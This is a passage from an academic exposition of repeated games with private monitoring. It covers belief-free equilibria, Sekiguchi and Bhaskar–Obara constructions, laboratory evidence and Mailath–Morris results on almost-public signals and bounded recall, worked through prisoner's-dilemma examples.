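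The theorems do apply to partially observable stochastic games, which are Dec-POMDPs in which the agents may have different payoffs. If the payoffs are identical, the best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium. A method that found the best equilibrium of every such game would therefore solve every decentralised control problem, so it cannot run in polynomial time. Garrido-Merchán calls these games NEXP-hard only in this sense and classifies the problem of finding an equilibrium separately. The argument does not establish hardness for repeated games, which are the special case with a single external state.

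Their difficulty comes from incentives. When agents share one goal, a coordinator can prescribe any rule to them. In a repeated game, each player must want to follow the rule after each of its own private histories. In the earlier example with independent errors, grim trigger fails this test because a player who sees a bad signal in the first period prefers not to punish.

The occupancy state still describes what an outsider can predict about play, and *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) proves that in stochastic games, too, it is enough to calculate the next occupancy state. But it no longer leads to a single best value, because a repeated game can have many equilibrium payoffs for the same distribution of private histories. Checking incentives also requires knowing what each player expects after each history, so the recursion would have to assign a set of such expectations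 to every distribution.

Secret deviations also complicate the analysis, because the planner forecasts histories by assuming that everyone follows the rules. If player 1 deviates, the true distribution of histories changes, but player 2 doesn't know this and keeps acting on the old one. To decide whether the deviation benefits player 1, a theorist has to follow a distribution that, of the two players, only player 1 can calculate. When the agents share a goal, the planner can skip this step, because a deviation that benefited one agent would benefit them all and would already be part of the best plan.

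The occupancy state also helps when the players' interests are completely opposed. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) uses it to divide such games into stages and solve them by dynamic programming. But a zero-sum game that is merely repeated is easy too. Each player can secure its stage-game value by playing the same optimal mixed action in every period, whatever signals it sees, so every equilibrium gives both players their stage-game values.

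The hard repeated games are those like the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. For these games, the theorems on decentralised control do not rule out a recursion on a small, fixed state.

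## Belief-free equilibria

Some equilibria under private monitoring have a recursion on a small state. The public method fails because each player's best reply depends on a belief about the other's private history. Theorists can avoid this problem by looking only for equilibria in which each player's plan is a best reply whatever the other has seen and done, so that the belief does not matter.

Kandori traces the idea to Piccione (2002), Obara (1999), and Ely and Välimäki (2002). Piccione's players can randomise between cooperation and defection after every history. Their strategy needs an automaton with infinitely many states, as Obara noted in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (1999), a different paper from the one Kandori credits. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), the working-paper version of Ely and Välimäki's article, proved a folk theorem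 for patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals. Ely and Välimäki's automaton has only two states.

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) gave the general definition for two players. In a belief-free equilibrium, for any private histories h₁ of player 1 and h₂ of player 2 of the same length, player 1's continuation strategy after h₁ and player 2's continuation strategy after h₂ are best replies to each other.

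Player 1's continuation strategy in a sequential equilibrium only has to be optimal given its beliefs about player 2's private history h₂, whereas in a belief-free equilibrium player 1 would have no reason to change its strategy even if it secretly learned h₂. Every belief-free equilibrium is therefore a sequential equilibrium. When all signals are public, perfect public equilibria are also belief-free, because each player already knows everything the others' strategies depend on.

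### The two-state construction

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player's private signal is wrong with probability 0.1. Each player is in one of two states, cooperating in R (reward) and defecting in P (punishment). A player in R moves to P with probability r after a bad signal, and a player in P moves to R with probability s after a good one. Otherwise the player stays in the same state.

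The aim is to choose r and s so that the other player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every period. Let V_R be player 1's average payoff when player 2 is in R, and V_P the payoff when player 2 is in P. If player 2 is in R, player 1's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting today are

- cooperate: (1 − δ) + δ[V_R − 0.1r(V_R − V_P)]
- defect: 2(1 − δ) + δ[V_R − 0.9r(V_R − V_P)]

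The two payoffs are equal if 0.8δr(V_R − V_P) = 1 − δ. The left side is the expected future loss from defecting, and the right side is the immediate gain. Since V_R must equal both payoffs, substituting this condition into the first line gives V_R = 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875.

If player 2 is in P, cooperating lowers player 1's payoff today by one unit and raises the probability of a good signal by 0.8. The same reasoning gives 0.8δs(V_R − V_P) = 1 − δ and V_P = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. V_R and V_P differ by 0.75, so both switching probabilities must equal (1 − δ)/(0.6δ), which is about 0.185 at δ = 0.9. This is a valid probability if δ is at least 0.625.

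The players' average payoffs now depend as follows on their current actions:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 0.875, 0.875 | 0.125, 0.875 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.125 |

Each player's payoff depends only on what the other is doing. Under grim trigger, a player who sees a bad signal in the first period knows that it is an error and prefers not to punish. Here the player also knows this, but punishing does not lower its payoff, so it is willing to move to P with probability 0.185. The possibility of punishment makes defection unprofitable for the other player.

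Correlation between the players' signals does not affect this equilibrium. Player 1's payoffs depend on how likely player 2 is to see a bad signal after each pair of actions, not on how that signal is related to player 1's own. Correlation would help player 1 guess player 2's state, but player 1 does not need to know it. The same two probabilities therefore work whether the errors are independent or always occur together, whereas pure grim trigger could be an equilibrium only if the errors were sufficiently correlated.

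### Why patience does not remove the loss

The players get 0.875 instead of 1 because they sometimes punish each other by mistake. To offset a gain of 1 from defecting, each bad signal must lower the other player's payoff by 1/0.8 = 1.25, measured in today's payoffs. A cooperator causes a bad signal one time in ten, and so loses 0.125 per period on average. As in the best strongly symmetric equilibria with a public signal, a higher δ does not reduce the loss, because the punishments become rarer but each matters more. More accurate signals do reduce it. With an error rate of ε, the payoff is 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.99 when ε is 0.01.

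When public signals show who defected, players can avoid such a loss by transferring continuation payoffs. Kandori points out that a belief-free punishment transfers nothing. When player 2 moves to P, player 1's payoff falls by 0.75, but player 2's payoff stays the same because it is indifferent between its own actions.

Each player expects a payoff of 0.875 at the start, when both are in R. With independent errors and δ = 0.9, play moves between long spells of mutual cooperation and long spells of mutual defection, and in the long run each outcome takes up about 44 per cent of periods. Other belief-free strategies give the same initial payoff with shorter punishments. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) uses the same prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff. A player always cooperates after a good signal and defects with a fixed probability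 after a bad one. With an error rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.9, that probability is 1/(1.6 × 0.9), or about 0.69. If both players start by cooperating, each again expects 0.875, but each cooperates in about 84 per cent of periods in the long run.

### A recursion on intervals

Ely and colleagues showed that belief-free equilibria have their own recursive structure. In each period of such an equilibrium, each of the two players has a set of actions that are optimal whatever has happened before. Ely and colleagues call this pair of sets the regime. In the two-state example, both players' sets are {C, D} in every period.

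If two belief-free equilibria have the same sequence of regimes, player 1's strategy from one and player 2's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium, because each uses only actions that are optimal against the other. The possible payoffs for a given sequence of regimes therefore form a rectangle, and one can work out each player's range separately. In the example, if player 1 starts in R and player 2 in P, player 1 gets 0.125 and player 2 gets 0.875. If the players choose their starting states at random, they can reach any pair of payoffs between 0.125 and 0.875.

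The recursion works on the range of payoffs for one player at a time. Fix a regime A₁ × A₂ and let W₁ be an interval of possible continuation payoffs for player 1. The interval supports a payoff v₁ today if player 2 has a mixed action α₂, using only actions in A₂, and there are promises w₁(a₂, y₂) in W₁ such that

v₁ ≥ (1 − δ)u₁(a₁, α₂) + δ Σ α₂(a₂)p(y₂|a₁, a₂)w₁(a₂, y₂)

for every action a₁ of player 1, with equality for the actions in A₁. The sum runs over player 2's actions a₂ and signals y₂. A pair of intervals is strongly self-generating if it supports all its own payoffs in this way, and every payoff pair in it is then a belief-free equilibrium payoff.

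In the public method, promised payoffs depended on a signal that both players saw. Here the promise to player 1 depends on player 2's action and signal, which player 1 does not see. Player 1 doesn't need to know the promise, because the same actions are optimal whatever it is. Payoffs can therefore serve as the state, although neither player knows both promises. Each player needs to know only what it has promised the other.

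As in the public case, applying the operation repeatedly, starting from all feasible payoffs, gives the largest strongly self-generating set. In the example with δ = 0.9, player 1's interval starts at [−1, 2], then shrinks to about [−0.89, 1.89], and converges to [0.125, 0.875]. At every step, the interval must be wide enough for the promised payoff to fall by 1.25(1 − δ)/δ after a bad signal. If δ is below 0.625, the interval eventually becomes too narrow and no payoffs remain for this regime.

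Ely and colleagues also proved a bang-bang result. For a given regime, or a fixed lottery over regimes, each player needs only a two-state automaton to reach every payoff in the largest set. Each player's two states correspond to the ends of the other player's payoff interval. To give the other player a payoff between those ends, a player chooses the state at random.

### Changing the regime over time

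With both players always indifferent, neither can get more than 0.875. The players can reach unequal payoffs by changing the regime, either through a public lottery or, if they are patient, in a fixed cycle. Suppose that in some periods player 1 may defect without consequences, while player 2 must still be willing to cooperate. For very patient players and an error rate of 0.1, the bounds for the two regimes are:

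| Regime | Player 1's lowest and highest payoff | Player 2's lowest and highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both indifferent | 0.125 and 0.875 | 0.125 and 0.875 |
| Player 1 free to defect, player 2 indifferent | 0 and 2 | 0.125 and −1.125 |

Ely and colleagues calculate such bounds from linear programs. The program for a player's highest payoff lets the other player choose an action and impose fines that depend on what it sees. The program for the lowest payoff replaces the fines with bonuses. In the second regime, player 2's "highest" payoff is below its "lowest", so the players can use this regime only part of the time. Player 2's average highest payoff must be no lower than its average lowest payoff, which limits the regime to three-eighths of the time. At that limit, player 1 gets about 1.30 and player 2 gets 0.125.

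As the errors disappear, the limit rises to half the time and the payoffs approach 3/2 and 0, a corner of the feasible and individually rational set. Olszewski shows that alternating between the two regimes does not quite work, because player 1 can then punish only every other period and must punish for two bad signals at once. The probabilities of defecting after each signal would add up to slightly more than 1. Olszewski instead gives player 1 free rein in m of every 2m + 1 periods. This leaves enough periods for punishment, and the share approaches half as m grows.

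### Payoffs that belief-free equilibria cannot reach

In the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria approximate every feasible and individually rational payoff pair when players are patient and signals are almost perfect. Ely and colleagues attribute this to an unusual feature of the game. Whatever the other player does, a player can reward them by cooperating, which guarantees them at least 1, or punish them by defecting, which holds them to at most 0.

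Few games have this feature, and in most others the folk theorem fails for belief-free equilibria even when the noise vanishes. In one version of the battle of the sexes, two players get 2 and 1 if they coordinate on player 1's favourite activity, 1 and 2 if they coordinate on player 2's, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. Each player's minmax payoff is 2/3. Belief-free equilibria reach only averages of the stage game's three Nash equilibrium payoffs, which are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). They cannot reach (1.3, 0.7), for example, although it is feasible and gives both players more than the minmax payoff.

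Belief-free equilibria can also rule out efficient payoffs. Ely and colleagues consider a one-sided prisoner's dilemma in which the best outcome gives both players 2, but one of them could get 3 by deviating. The total payoff in a belief-free equilibrium is at most 11/3, compared with 4 at the best outcome. In another of their games, the only belief-free equilibrium payoff is the stage game's Nash equilibrium payoff of 1/5 each, however patient the players are, although they could average 1/2 each by alternating between two other outcomes.

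When signals are noisy, belief-free equilibria also limit the payoffs players can reach in the prisoner's dilemma. With an error rate of 0.1, the two players' payoffs add up to at most 1.75, even if both are very patient. Better signals never shrink the set of payoffs that patient players can reach. Later folk theorems avoid these limits by imposing the belief-free condition only at the start of long blocks of periods.

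The method also becomes harder with more than two players. The definition still applies, but the payoffs no longer form a product of intervals, so one cannot calculate each player's range separately.

### Weakly belief-free equilibria

Kandori asked how much more players could achieve if they had to make one simple inference. In a weakly belief-free equilibrium, a player needs no belief about the others' histories up to and including their latest actions. The player only has to infer what signals the others may have just received, and the monitoring technology gives the probabilities of those signals for any pair of latest actions.

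The recursion now runs on reduced games, whose payoffs are the players' average payoffs from the current period on. Suppose strategies depend only on the previous period's action and signal. Let g(a) be the stage-game payoffs, and let u and v be the reduced games for this period and the next. Then

u(a) = (1 − δ)g(a) + δ Σ q(a′|a)v(a′),

where q(a′|a) is the probability that the strategies lead from actions a today to a′ tomorrow. The players' private signals act as recommendations for tomorrow's actions. Kandori requires these recommendations to form a correlated equilibrium of v after every a, including those that the players were not supposed to choose.

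This requirement removes the need for longer inferences. A player may be unsure which actions the others took last period, so the distribution it faces is an average of several distributions, one for each possibility. Each is a correlated equilibrium of the same game, and any average of correlated equilibria is also one. The player therefore wants to follow its signal whatever it believes about last period's actions. A set of reduced games is self-generating if every game in it can be built in this way from another game in the set. The largest bounded self-generating set yields all the weakly belief-free equilibria with one-period memory.

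The table for the two-state construction is a reduced game in which every joint distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium, because no player's action affects its own payoff. Kandori gives an example that works differently. It is a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1 each for mutual cooperation, 3/2 to a lone defector, −1/6 to the player defected on and 0 each for mutual defection. Each player cooperates after a good signal and defects after a bad one, without randomising. At δ = 0.99 the reduced game is:

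| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 0.641, 0.641 | 0.629, 0.643 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0.643, 0.629 | 0.628, 0.628 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The signals help because, with probability at least two-thirds, exactly one player sees a good signal, whatever the actions. After one player defects alone, the defector most likely sees a good signal and the other player a bad one. In that case, the defector cooperates next period while the other player defects. This punishment, unlike a belief-free one, therefore benefits the player who was wronged.

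In this game, the two players' payoffs in a belief-free equilibrium total at most 8/7 (about 1.14), however patient the players are. In every cell of Kandori's reduced game, their payoffs total more than 1.25. Both figures are well below the 2 that uninterrupted cooperation would yield.

Each player also strictly prefers the action the strategy prescribes, so the strategy remains an equilibrium after small changes in the payoffs, the signal probabilities or the discount factor. But after mutual cooperation and a good signal, cooperating again raises a player's average payoff by less than 0.00001, and the strategy is an equilibrium only if δ is at least about 0.9895. The strategy also requires correlated signals, because Matsushima's theorem rules out this kind of cooperation when signals are independent.

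### Objections to exact indifference

Belief-free cooperation requires each player to randomise with exactly the right probabilities, even though the player's own payoffs don't favour those probabilities over others. Suppose the players in the two-state example switch states with probability 0.185, but the error rate is 0.11 instead of 0.1. At δ = 0.9, defecting still brings an immediate gain of 0.1 in average payoff, but the expected future loss is only 0.0975, so both players prefer to defect in every period. At an error rate of 0.09, they prefer to cooperate in every period, so neither wants to punish.

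The right probabilities also depend on the discount factor, falling from about 0.185 at δ = 0.9 to 0.088 at δ = 0.95. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. Under perfect monitoring, a version of the folk theorem still holds for these strategies. With conditionally independent private signals, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium in such strategies is to play the stage game's Nash equilibrium in every period.

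Bhaskar raised another objection in 2000, about why players would randomise. John Harsanyi justified mixed strategies by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player knows. The player then almost always has a definite preference, but its behaviour looks random to the others. A mixed equilibrium that approximates such behaviour is called purifiable.

Belief-free equilibria are hard to justify by adding small payoff shocks to the game. Players in these equilibria must defect more often after a bad signal. But if the shocks have the same distribution in every period, a player who is otherwise indifferent would defect equally often after either signal.

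Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, added independent payoff shocks in every period to the game with perfect monitoring, where Ely and Välimäki's strategies also work. They found that, for almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibrium with one-period memory in the game with shocks approximates these strategies. Kandori reports that strategies with infinite memory can approximate them, and that Bhaskar and colleagues expect that strategies with finite memory cannot.

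The equilibria therefore survive under perfect monitoring, but they require much more complex behaviour and so lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive. It is also unclear how far this defence extends to private monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, both players see the histories on which the small payoff differences depend. Barton's theorem is an obstacle to extending the defence to conditionally independent private signals.

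### Invasion by defectors

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considered a large population whose members meet in pairs to play the repeated game. Everyone follows the same belief-free strategy until a few people switch to another. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if those who switch always do worse than the rest of the population, unless their new strategy leads to the same behaviour.

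In the two-state example at δ = 0.9, suppose the newcomers always defect. Against someone who starts in R, a newcomer gets 0.875, the same as everyone else, because any strategy is a best reply. When two newcomers meet, each gets 0. But a member of the original population who meets a newcomer gets about −0.44, because it cooperates until it moves to P. The newcomers therefore do better on average whatever their share of the population, so defection spreads.

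Heller proved that a belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable only if the players play Nash equilibria of the stage game regardless of what they have seen. Since some plausible equilibria also fail this test, Heller proposed a weaker one, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of successful invasions can lead to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only symmetric belief-free equilibrium that passes the weaker test.

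Kandori's weakly belief-free example withstands such invasions because its players have strict incentives. But Heller cites a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in the monitoring structure. Heller suggests that permanent defection may be the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust both to these changes and to changes in opponents' behaviour. It remains open whether some other strategy could sustain stable cooperation with conditionally independent signals and no communication.

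### How people play

If these objections are right, people should find it hard to cooperate when signals are private. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this in a laboratory in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Their subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended after each round with probability 0.1, so anyone maximising expected earnings would give the next round a weight of 0.9. In the treatments with imperfect monitoring, each signal was wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The weight and the error probability are the same as in the two-state example.

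The experiment had three treatments:

| Treatment | What a subject saw after each round |
|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | The other player's action |
| Public monitoring | Both signals, one about each player's action |
| Private monitoring | Only the signal about the other player's action |

Expected payoffs were the same in all three treatments. Subjects' earnings also varied at random in the same way in each, even under perfect monitoring, so differences in risk could not explain differences in behaviour.

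Subjects cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under the other two types of monitoring. They took the same action as their partner slightly less often, but still much more often than if they had chosen independently.

The strategies differed more. Aoyagi and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not punish after a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after a punishment. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient under public and private monitoring, but none was lenient under perfect monitoring. They were less forgiving under private monitoring than under public monitoring. Strategies were also more complex under private and public monitoring than under perfect monitoring, as measured by the number of states an automaton needs to carry them out. Earlier experiments had found that most subjects under perfect monitoring use simple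 rules such as grim trigger, tit-for-tat or permanent defection.

The extra complexity is broadly consistent with the theory, but it is not evidence of belief-free play. An automaton can have many states without randomising, and the belief-free construction needs only two states, though it must randomise with exact probabilities.

Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama that tests a more specific prediction. In belief-free equilibria with one-period memory, players should react less strongly to a bad signal when signals are more accurate, because a weaker reaction is then enough to deter defection. In Olszewski's version at δ = 0.9, the probability of defecting after a bad signal falls from 0.69 to 0.62 when the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Matsushima and Toyama's subjects instead responded more strongly to more accurate signals. Matsushima and Toyama suggest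 that the subjects were following a form of tit-for-tat influenced by the psychological costs of cooperating and defecting.

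## Equilibria that rely on beliefs, and nearly public signals

Belief-free equilibria avoid inference by making players indifferent between their actions. In an older approach, players still make inferences, but their strategies are chosen to make this easy. The players randomise once, at the start, and from then on each strictly prefers the action its strategy prescribes.

### Doubt about how the other player began

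With independent signals, pure grim trigger fails because each player is certain that the other cooperated in the first period. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, removed this certainty by having each player secretly and randomly choose either grim trigger or permanent defection before the game. A bad signal in the first period is then evidence that the other player chose permanent defection.

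Suppose each signal is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and each player chooses permanent defection at the start with probability 0.1. After cooperating in the first period, a player believes that the other is still cooperating with probability 0.89 if the signal was good and 0.45 if it was bad. Under pure grim trigger, these beliefs arise one period later.

These probabilities do not give an equilibrium. A player who randomises at the start must be indifferent at a belief of 0.9, so they would defect even after a good signal, when their belief is only 0.889.

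If the players draw permanent defection with probability 0.2 instead, the problem disappears. They are indifferent between the plans when δ is about 0.69, and after the first period they hold these beliefs:

| First period | Probability that the other is still cooperating | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 0.88 | Cooperate |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 0.28 | Defect |
| Defected, good signal | 0.10 | Defect |
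| Defected, bad signal | 0.03 | Defect |

Further good signals raise a cooperating player's belief towards 0.8875. A bad signal lowers it to 0.42 or less, even after a long run of good ones. Once a player starts to defect, its belief stays far below 0.8, so the player has no reason to stop.

### One number as the state

Bhaskar and Obara defined the strategy in terms of beliefs. The other player is always following either grim trigger or permanent defection, so a player's private history matters only through the probability μ that the other is still cooperating.

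A player cooperates if μ is above the cut-off π, at which grim trigger and permanent defection are equally good, and defects if it is below. At the start μ equals π, and each player cooperates with probability π, which keeps the other indifferent. With independent errors of 0.1, the cut-off in the prisoner's dilemma used here is

π = (1 − 0.81δ)/(0.8δ).

The strategy is an equilibrium if the cut-off π is between 0.42 and 0.8875, so δ must be between about 0.66 and 0.87. If players are less patient, even a long run of good signals does not make them confident enough to cooperate. If they are more patient, they are too reluctant to punish. At δ = 0.9, for example, the cut-off is 0.38, and a player who sees a bad signal after many good ones still has a belief of 0.42 and would ignore the signal.

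The rule covers every belief that can arise, so it also specifies what players should do after their own deviations, which makes the equilibrium sequential. Sekiguchi worked less directly, looking first for a Nash equilibrium, which need only be optimal on the path of play. He then used the fact that a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome exists whenever every signal can follow every action.

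Confining the indifference to the first period answers one of the objections to belief-free equilibria. Bhaskar and Obara cite a result of Bhaskar's for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's payoffs vary slightly at random and only that player knows them. Some players then strictly prefer to cooperate in the first period and others to defect, and all of them follow the trigger strategy afterwards, whatever their later payoffs. The probability of cooperating in the first period must still change with the discount factor, from 0.80 at δ = 0.69 to 0.70 at δ = 0.73, so the strategy does not meet the requirement in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that one strategy be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors.

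### From moderately to very patient players

Each player's payoff is about 0.53 at δ = 0.69. It rises to just under 0.65 as δ falls towards 0.66, because less patient players must start with grim trigger more often to stay indifferent. With an error rate of 0.01, the construction works down to a δ of about 0.51 and yields almost 0.97. As the errors vanish and δ approaches 1/2, the payoff approaches 1.

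More patient players can achieve the same payoffs if they see a public random draw after each period and use it to decide whether to continue the current round of play or forget the past and draw new plans. The chance of restarting reduces the weight they put on later rewards and punishments within the round. At δ = 0.9, they continue with probability 0.77, so this weight is 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69, as in the example above.

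Without public draws, the players can split the repeated game into several separate games that take turns, a device introduced by Glenn Ellison. With three games, they play the first in periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, and when playing it they ignore what happens in the other two. At δ = 0.9, each game has an effective discount factor of 0.9³ = 0.729, which is inside the required range and gives a payoff of about 0.41. A fourth game would lower the factor to 0.656, just outside the range. At δ = 0.99, the players can choose the factor more finely. With 41 games it is 0.662, and the payoff is about 0.63.

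In both efficiency results, the players can get payoffs as close to 1 each as they like if their signals are accurate enough. Sekiguchi's result requires patient players and an assumption about the stage-game payoffs. Bhaskar and Obara dropped the payoff assumption, and with public draws their result requires only a δ above 1/2 in this game. In both results, the required accuracy depends on how close to 1 the target payoff is, so neither guarantees near-efficiency at a fixed error rate. At an error rate of 0.1, the payoff from this construction stays below 0.65, whereas the belief-free equilibrium gives 0.875.

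In a more general version, Bhaskar and Obara allow many good and bad signals. Good signals must be almost certain when both players cooperate, but a defection needs only some fixed probability of producing a bad signal, so many defections may go unnoticed.

With public draws, the same approach reaches unequal payoffs. To approximate payoffs of 3/2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates with high probability. After each period, a public draw decides whether this phase ends. When it ends, player 1 starts grim trigger if its last signal was good and permanent defection if it was bad. This gives player 2 a reason to cooperate during the phase. With nearly perfect signals and δ = 0.6, the phase ends with probability 2/3 each period.

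Player 2's occasional defections again make a bad signal informative. Player 1 cannot randomise in the same way, because it would have to be willing to cooperate, and cooperating never yields more than 1 in a period. Player 2 therefore knows that any good signal it sees during this phase is an error. Its inference about player 1's signal depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Bhaskar and Obara handle this by imposing a condition on the correlation between errors, a condition that independent errors satisfy in this game. They then approximate every feasible and individually rational payoff pair.

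They also extend the near-efficiency result to more than two players. Each player then mainly needs to judge whether anyone has begun to defect, since one defector soon leads the rest to defect. The proof requires that, as signals improve, a player who sees a bad signal does not become almost certain that everyone else is still cooperating. Sekiguchi applies the original idea to barter among several traders, each of whom can make a costly effort to improve the goods they supply.

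### What Compte's result rules out

Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, seems to point the other way. He shows that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private signals, when players are patient enough, every equilibrium in trigger strategies gives them payoffs arbitrarily close to those of mutual defection. In his trigger strategies, a player who has started to defect never returns to cooperation.

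When players initially mix between grim trigger and permanent defection, their payoff falls as they become more patient. With an error rate of 0.1, two players who both start with grim trigger cooperate for only about five periods on average before one of them sees a false bad signal, and patient players give those five periods little weight. The payoff falls from 0.65 at δ = 0.66 to 0.12 at δ = 0.87, and beyond that the mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

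With public signals, patient players could avoid this loss by using a public coin flip to decide whether to punish a bad signal, and letting most go unpunished. This worked because they all began the rare punishments together.

The positive results are consistent with Compte's because in them very patient players return to cooperation. After a restart, a player who was defecting may draw grim trigger and so cooperate again. When play rotates among several games, a player may defect in one and cooperate in the next. Compte's result doesn't cover these strategies or the belief-free automata that move back from punishment to reward.

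### Copying a public equilibrium

The efficiency results above need signals that are accurate about actions, whereas another line of research assumes signals on which the players nearly always agree. For example, two firms might read slightly different reports of the same market price. The price may be weak evidence of what either firm did, but each firm can be almost sure of what the other has read.

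Mailath and Morris call monitoring almost public when each private signal corresponds to a value of some public signal and two conditions hold for a small ε. First, the probability that all players see a given value is within ε of that value's probability in the public game. Second, a player who sees the value believes with probability at least 1 − ε that everyone else has seen it. The second condition means that when all players have seen the value, this fact is approximate common knowledge, because each player is nearly certain of it.

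To carry a public equilibrium over to the private game, each player runs its own copy of the public automaton. The automaton's state is common knowledge in the public game, but in the private game each player has a private state that depends on its own signals. Mailath and Morris showed in 2002 that an equilibrium survives if it is strict and if, after every history, each player is nearly certain that all the others are in the same state as itself. An equilibrium is strict if each player strictly prefers the prescribed action in every state.

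Take the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8 and a public signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.3 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. Two simple rules are strict perfect public equilibria:

- Under grim trigger, each player gets about 0.71.
- Under the last-signal rule, the players cooperate in the first period and after every good signal, and defect after every bad one. Each gets about 0.82.

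Now suppose each player independently misreads the signal with probability 0.001. Under the last-signal rule, a player prefers to cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above about 0.9. It puts that probability at 0.995 or more after a good signal and at 0.01 or less after a bad one, whatever happened earlier. So the rule is still an equilibrium, and the payoff barely changes.

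### Why permanent punishment can fail

Grim trigger is not an equilibrium in this example. Suppose player 1 sees a bad signal in the first period. It is 99 per cent sure that player 2 saw the same signal, so it starts to defect. It then sees one good signal after another.

While player 1 is defecting, a good signal has probability 0.3 if player 2 is cooperating and 0.2 if player 2 is defecting too. Each good signal therefore multiplies the odds that player 2 is still cooperating by about 1.5. The signals do not end player 1's punishment, since grim trigger never ends, and if player 2 is cooperating, it has almost certainly seen the same good signals and carried on. Player 1's belief changes as follows:

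| Good signals since the first bad one | Probability that player 2 is still cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 13 | 0.64 |

Once this probability exceeds about 0.59, player 1 would do better to restart grim trigger by cooperating, but the rule requires it to keep defecting. Thirteen such signals in a row are extremely unlikely, but a Nash equilibrium requires optimal behaviour after every history that has positive probability. Copying grim trigger therefore does not give an equilibrium.

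Making the signals more nearly public only delays the problem. If the players misread one signal in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, player 1 starts out 99.99 per cent sure that player 2 is punishing too, and changes its mind after 24 good signals instead of 13. Other histories cause no difficulty, because player 1 remains confident that both are punishing after repeated bad signals and that both are cooperating after an unbroken run of good ones.

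Whether grim trigger fails in this way depends on the signal probabilities. If a good signal were more likely when both players defect than when only one does, a run of good signals would make player 1 more confident that player 2 is punishing. Mailath and Morris show that a slightly richer private signal can make grim trigger fail again.

Suppose a good signal has probability 0.3 if one player cooperates and 0.4 if neither does, but player 1 can distinguish two kinds of good signal, bright and dull. A bright signal has probability 0.2 if one player cooperates and 0.1 if neither does. A dull signal has probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Player 1's strategy prescribes the same response to both kinds, but player 1 draws different conclusions from them about what player 2 is doing. While player 1 is defecting, each bright signal doubles the odds that player 2 is cooperating,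 and a long enough run of them makes continued punishment a mistake.

### Bounded recall

The last-signal rule survives because disagreements about old signals stop affecting play. A strategy profile has bounded recall if, for some fixed number L, the date and the last L signals are enough to determine what everyone does next. Players then need to agree only about those L signals, and they almost certainly do if monitoring is close enough to public. Mailath and Morris prove that every strict perfect public equilibrium with bounded recall gives an equilibrium of every private-monitoring game sufficiently close to the public one, with nearly the same payoffs.

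Under grim trigger, a bad signal in period 1 still affects behaviour in period 1,000, so no fixed number L of recent signals is enough to determine behaviour. An automaton with K states has either a recall of at most K(K − 1) signals or unbounded recall. To test whether a two-state automaton has bounded recall, it is therefore enough to check whether the last two signals determine its state.

Mailath and Morris's main negative result (2006) is that bounded recall is essentially the only behaviour that lets players coordinate when monitoring is almost public. It covers strict public equilibria that use finitely many states and are separating. A profile is separating if some infinite sequence of signals keeps players who start in different states from ever reaching the same state, and makes them choose different actions infinitely often. If at least one player's private signals are rich enough,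 no such profile remains a Nash equilibrium once monitoring is sufficiently close to public. Signals are rich enough, roughly, if for every public signal and every action the others might be taking, some combination of private signals consistent with that public signal favours that action over every alternative.

The proof generalises the example of the repeated good signals. It uses a cycle of signals that returns players to the states they were in. Each round of the cycle increases one player's belief that all the others are in a different state from its own, so the argument works however small that belief was initially.

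The word "essentially" is needed because a profile can have unbounded recall without being separating, if players in different states nearly always behave alike. Mailath and Morris give one example, which also fails under private monitoring, but they do not know whether all such profiles fail. The theorem also doesn't cover equilibria that rely on indifference. Players can sometimes still approximate grim trigger by randomising, as in Sekiguchi's construction.

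The theorem also concerns particular strategies rather than payoffs, so a different strategy might give the same payoffs and survive. Mailath and Morris point out that if we try to repair grim trigger by changing what players do after the rare problematic histories, each change seems to require others, until little of the original strategy is left.

### What bounded recall costs

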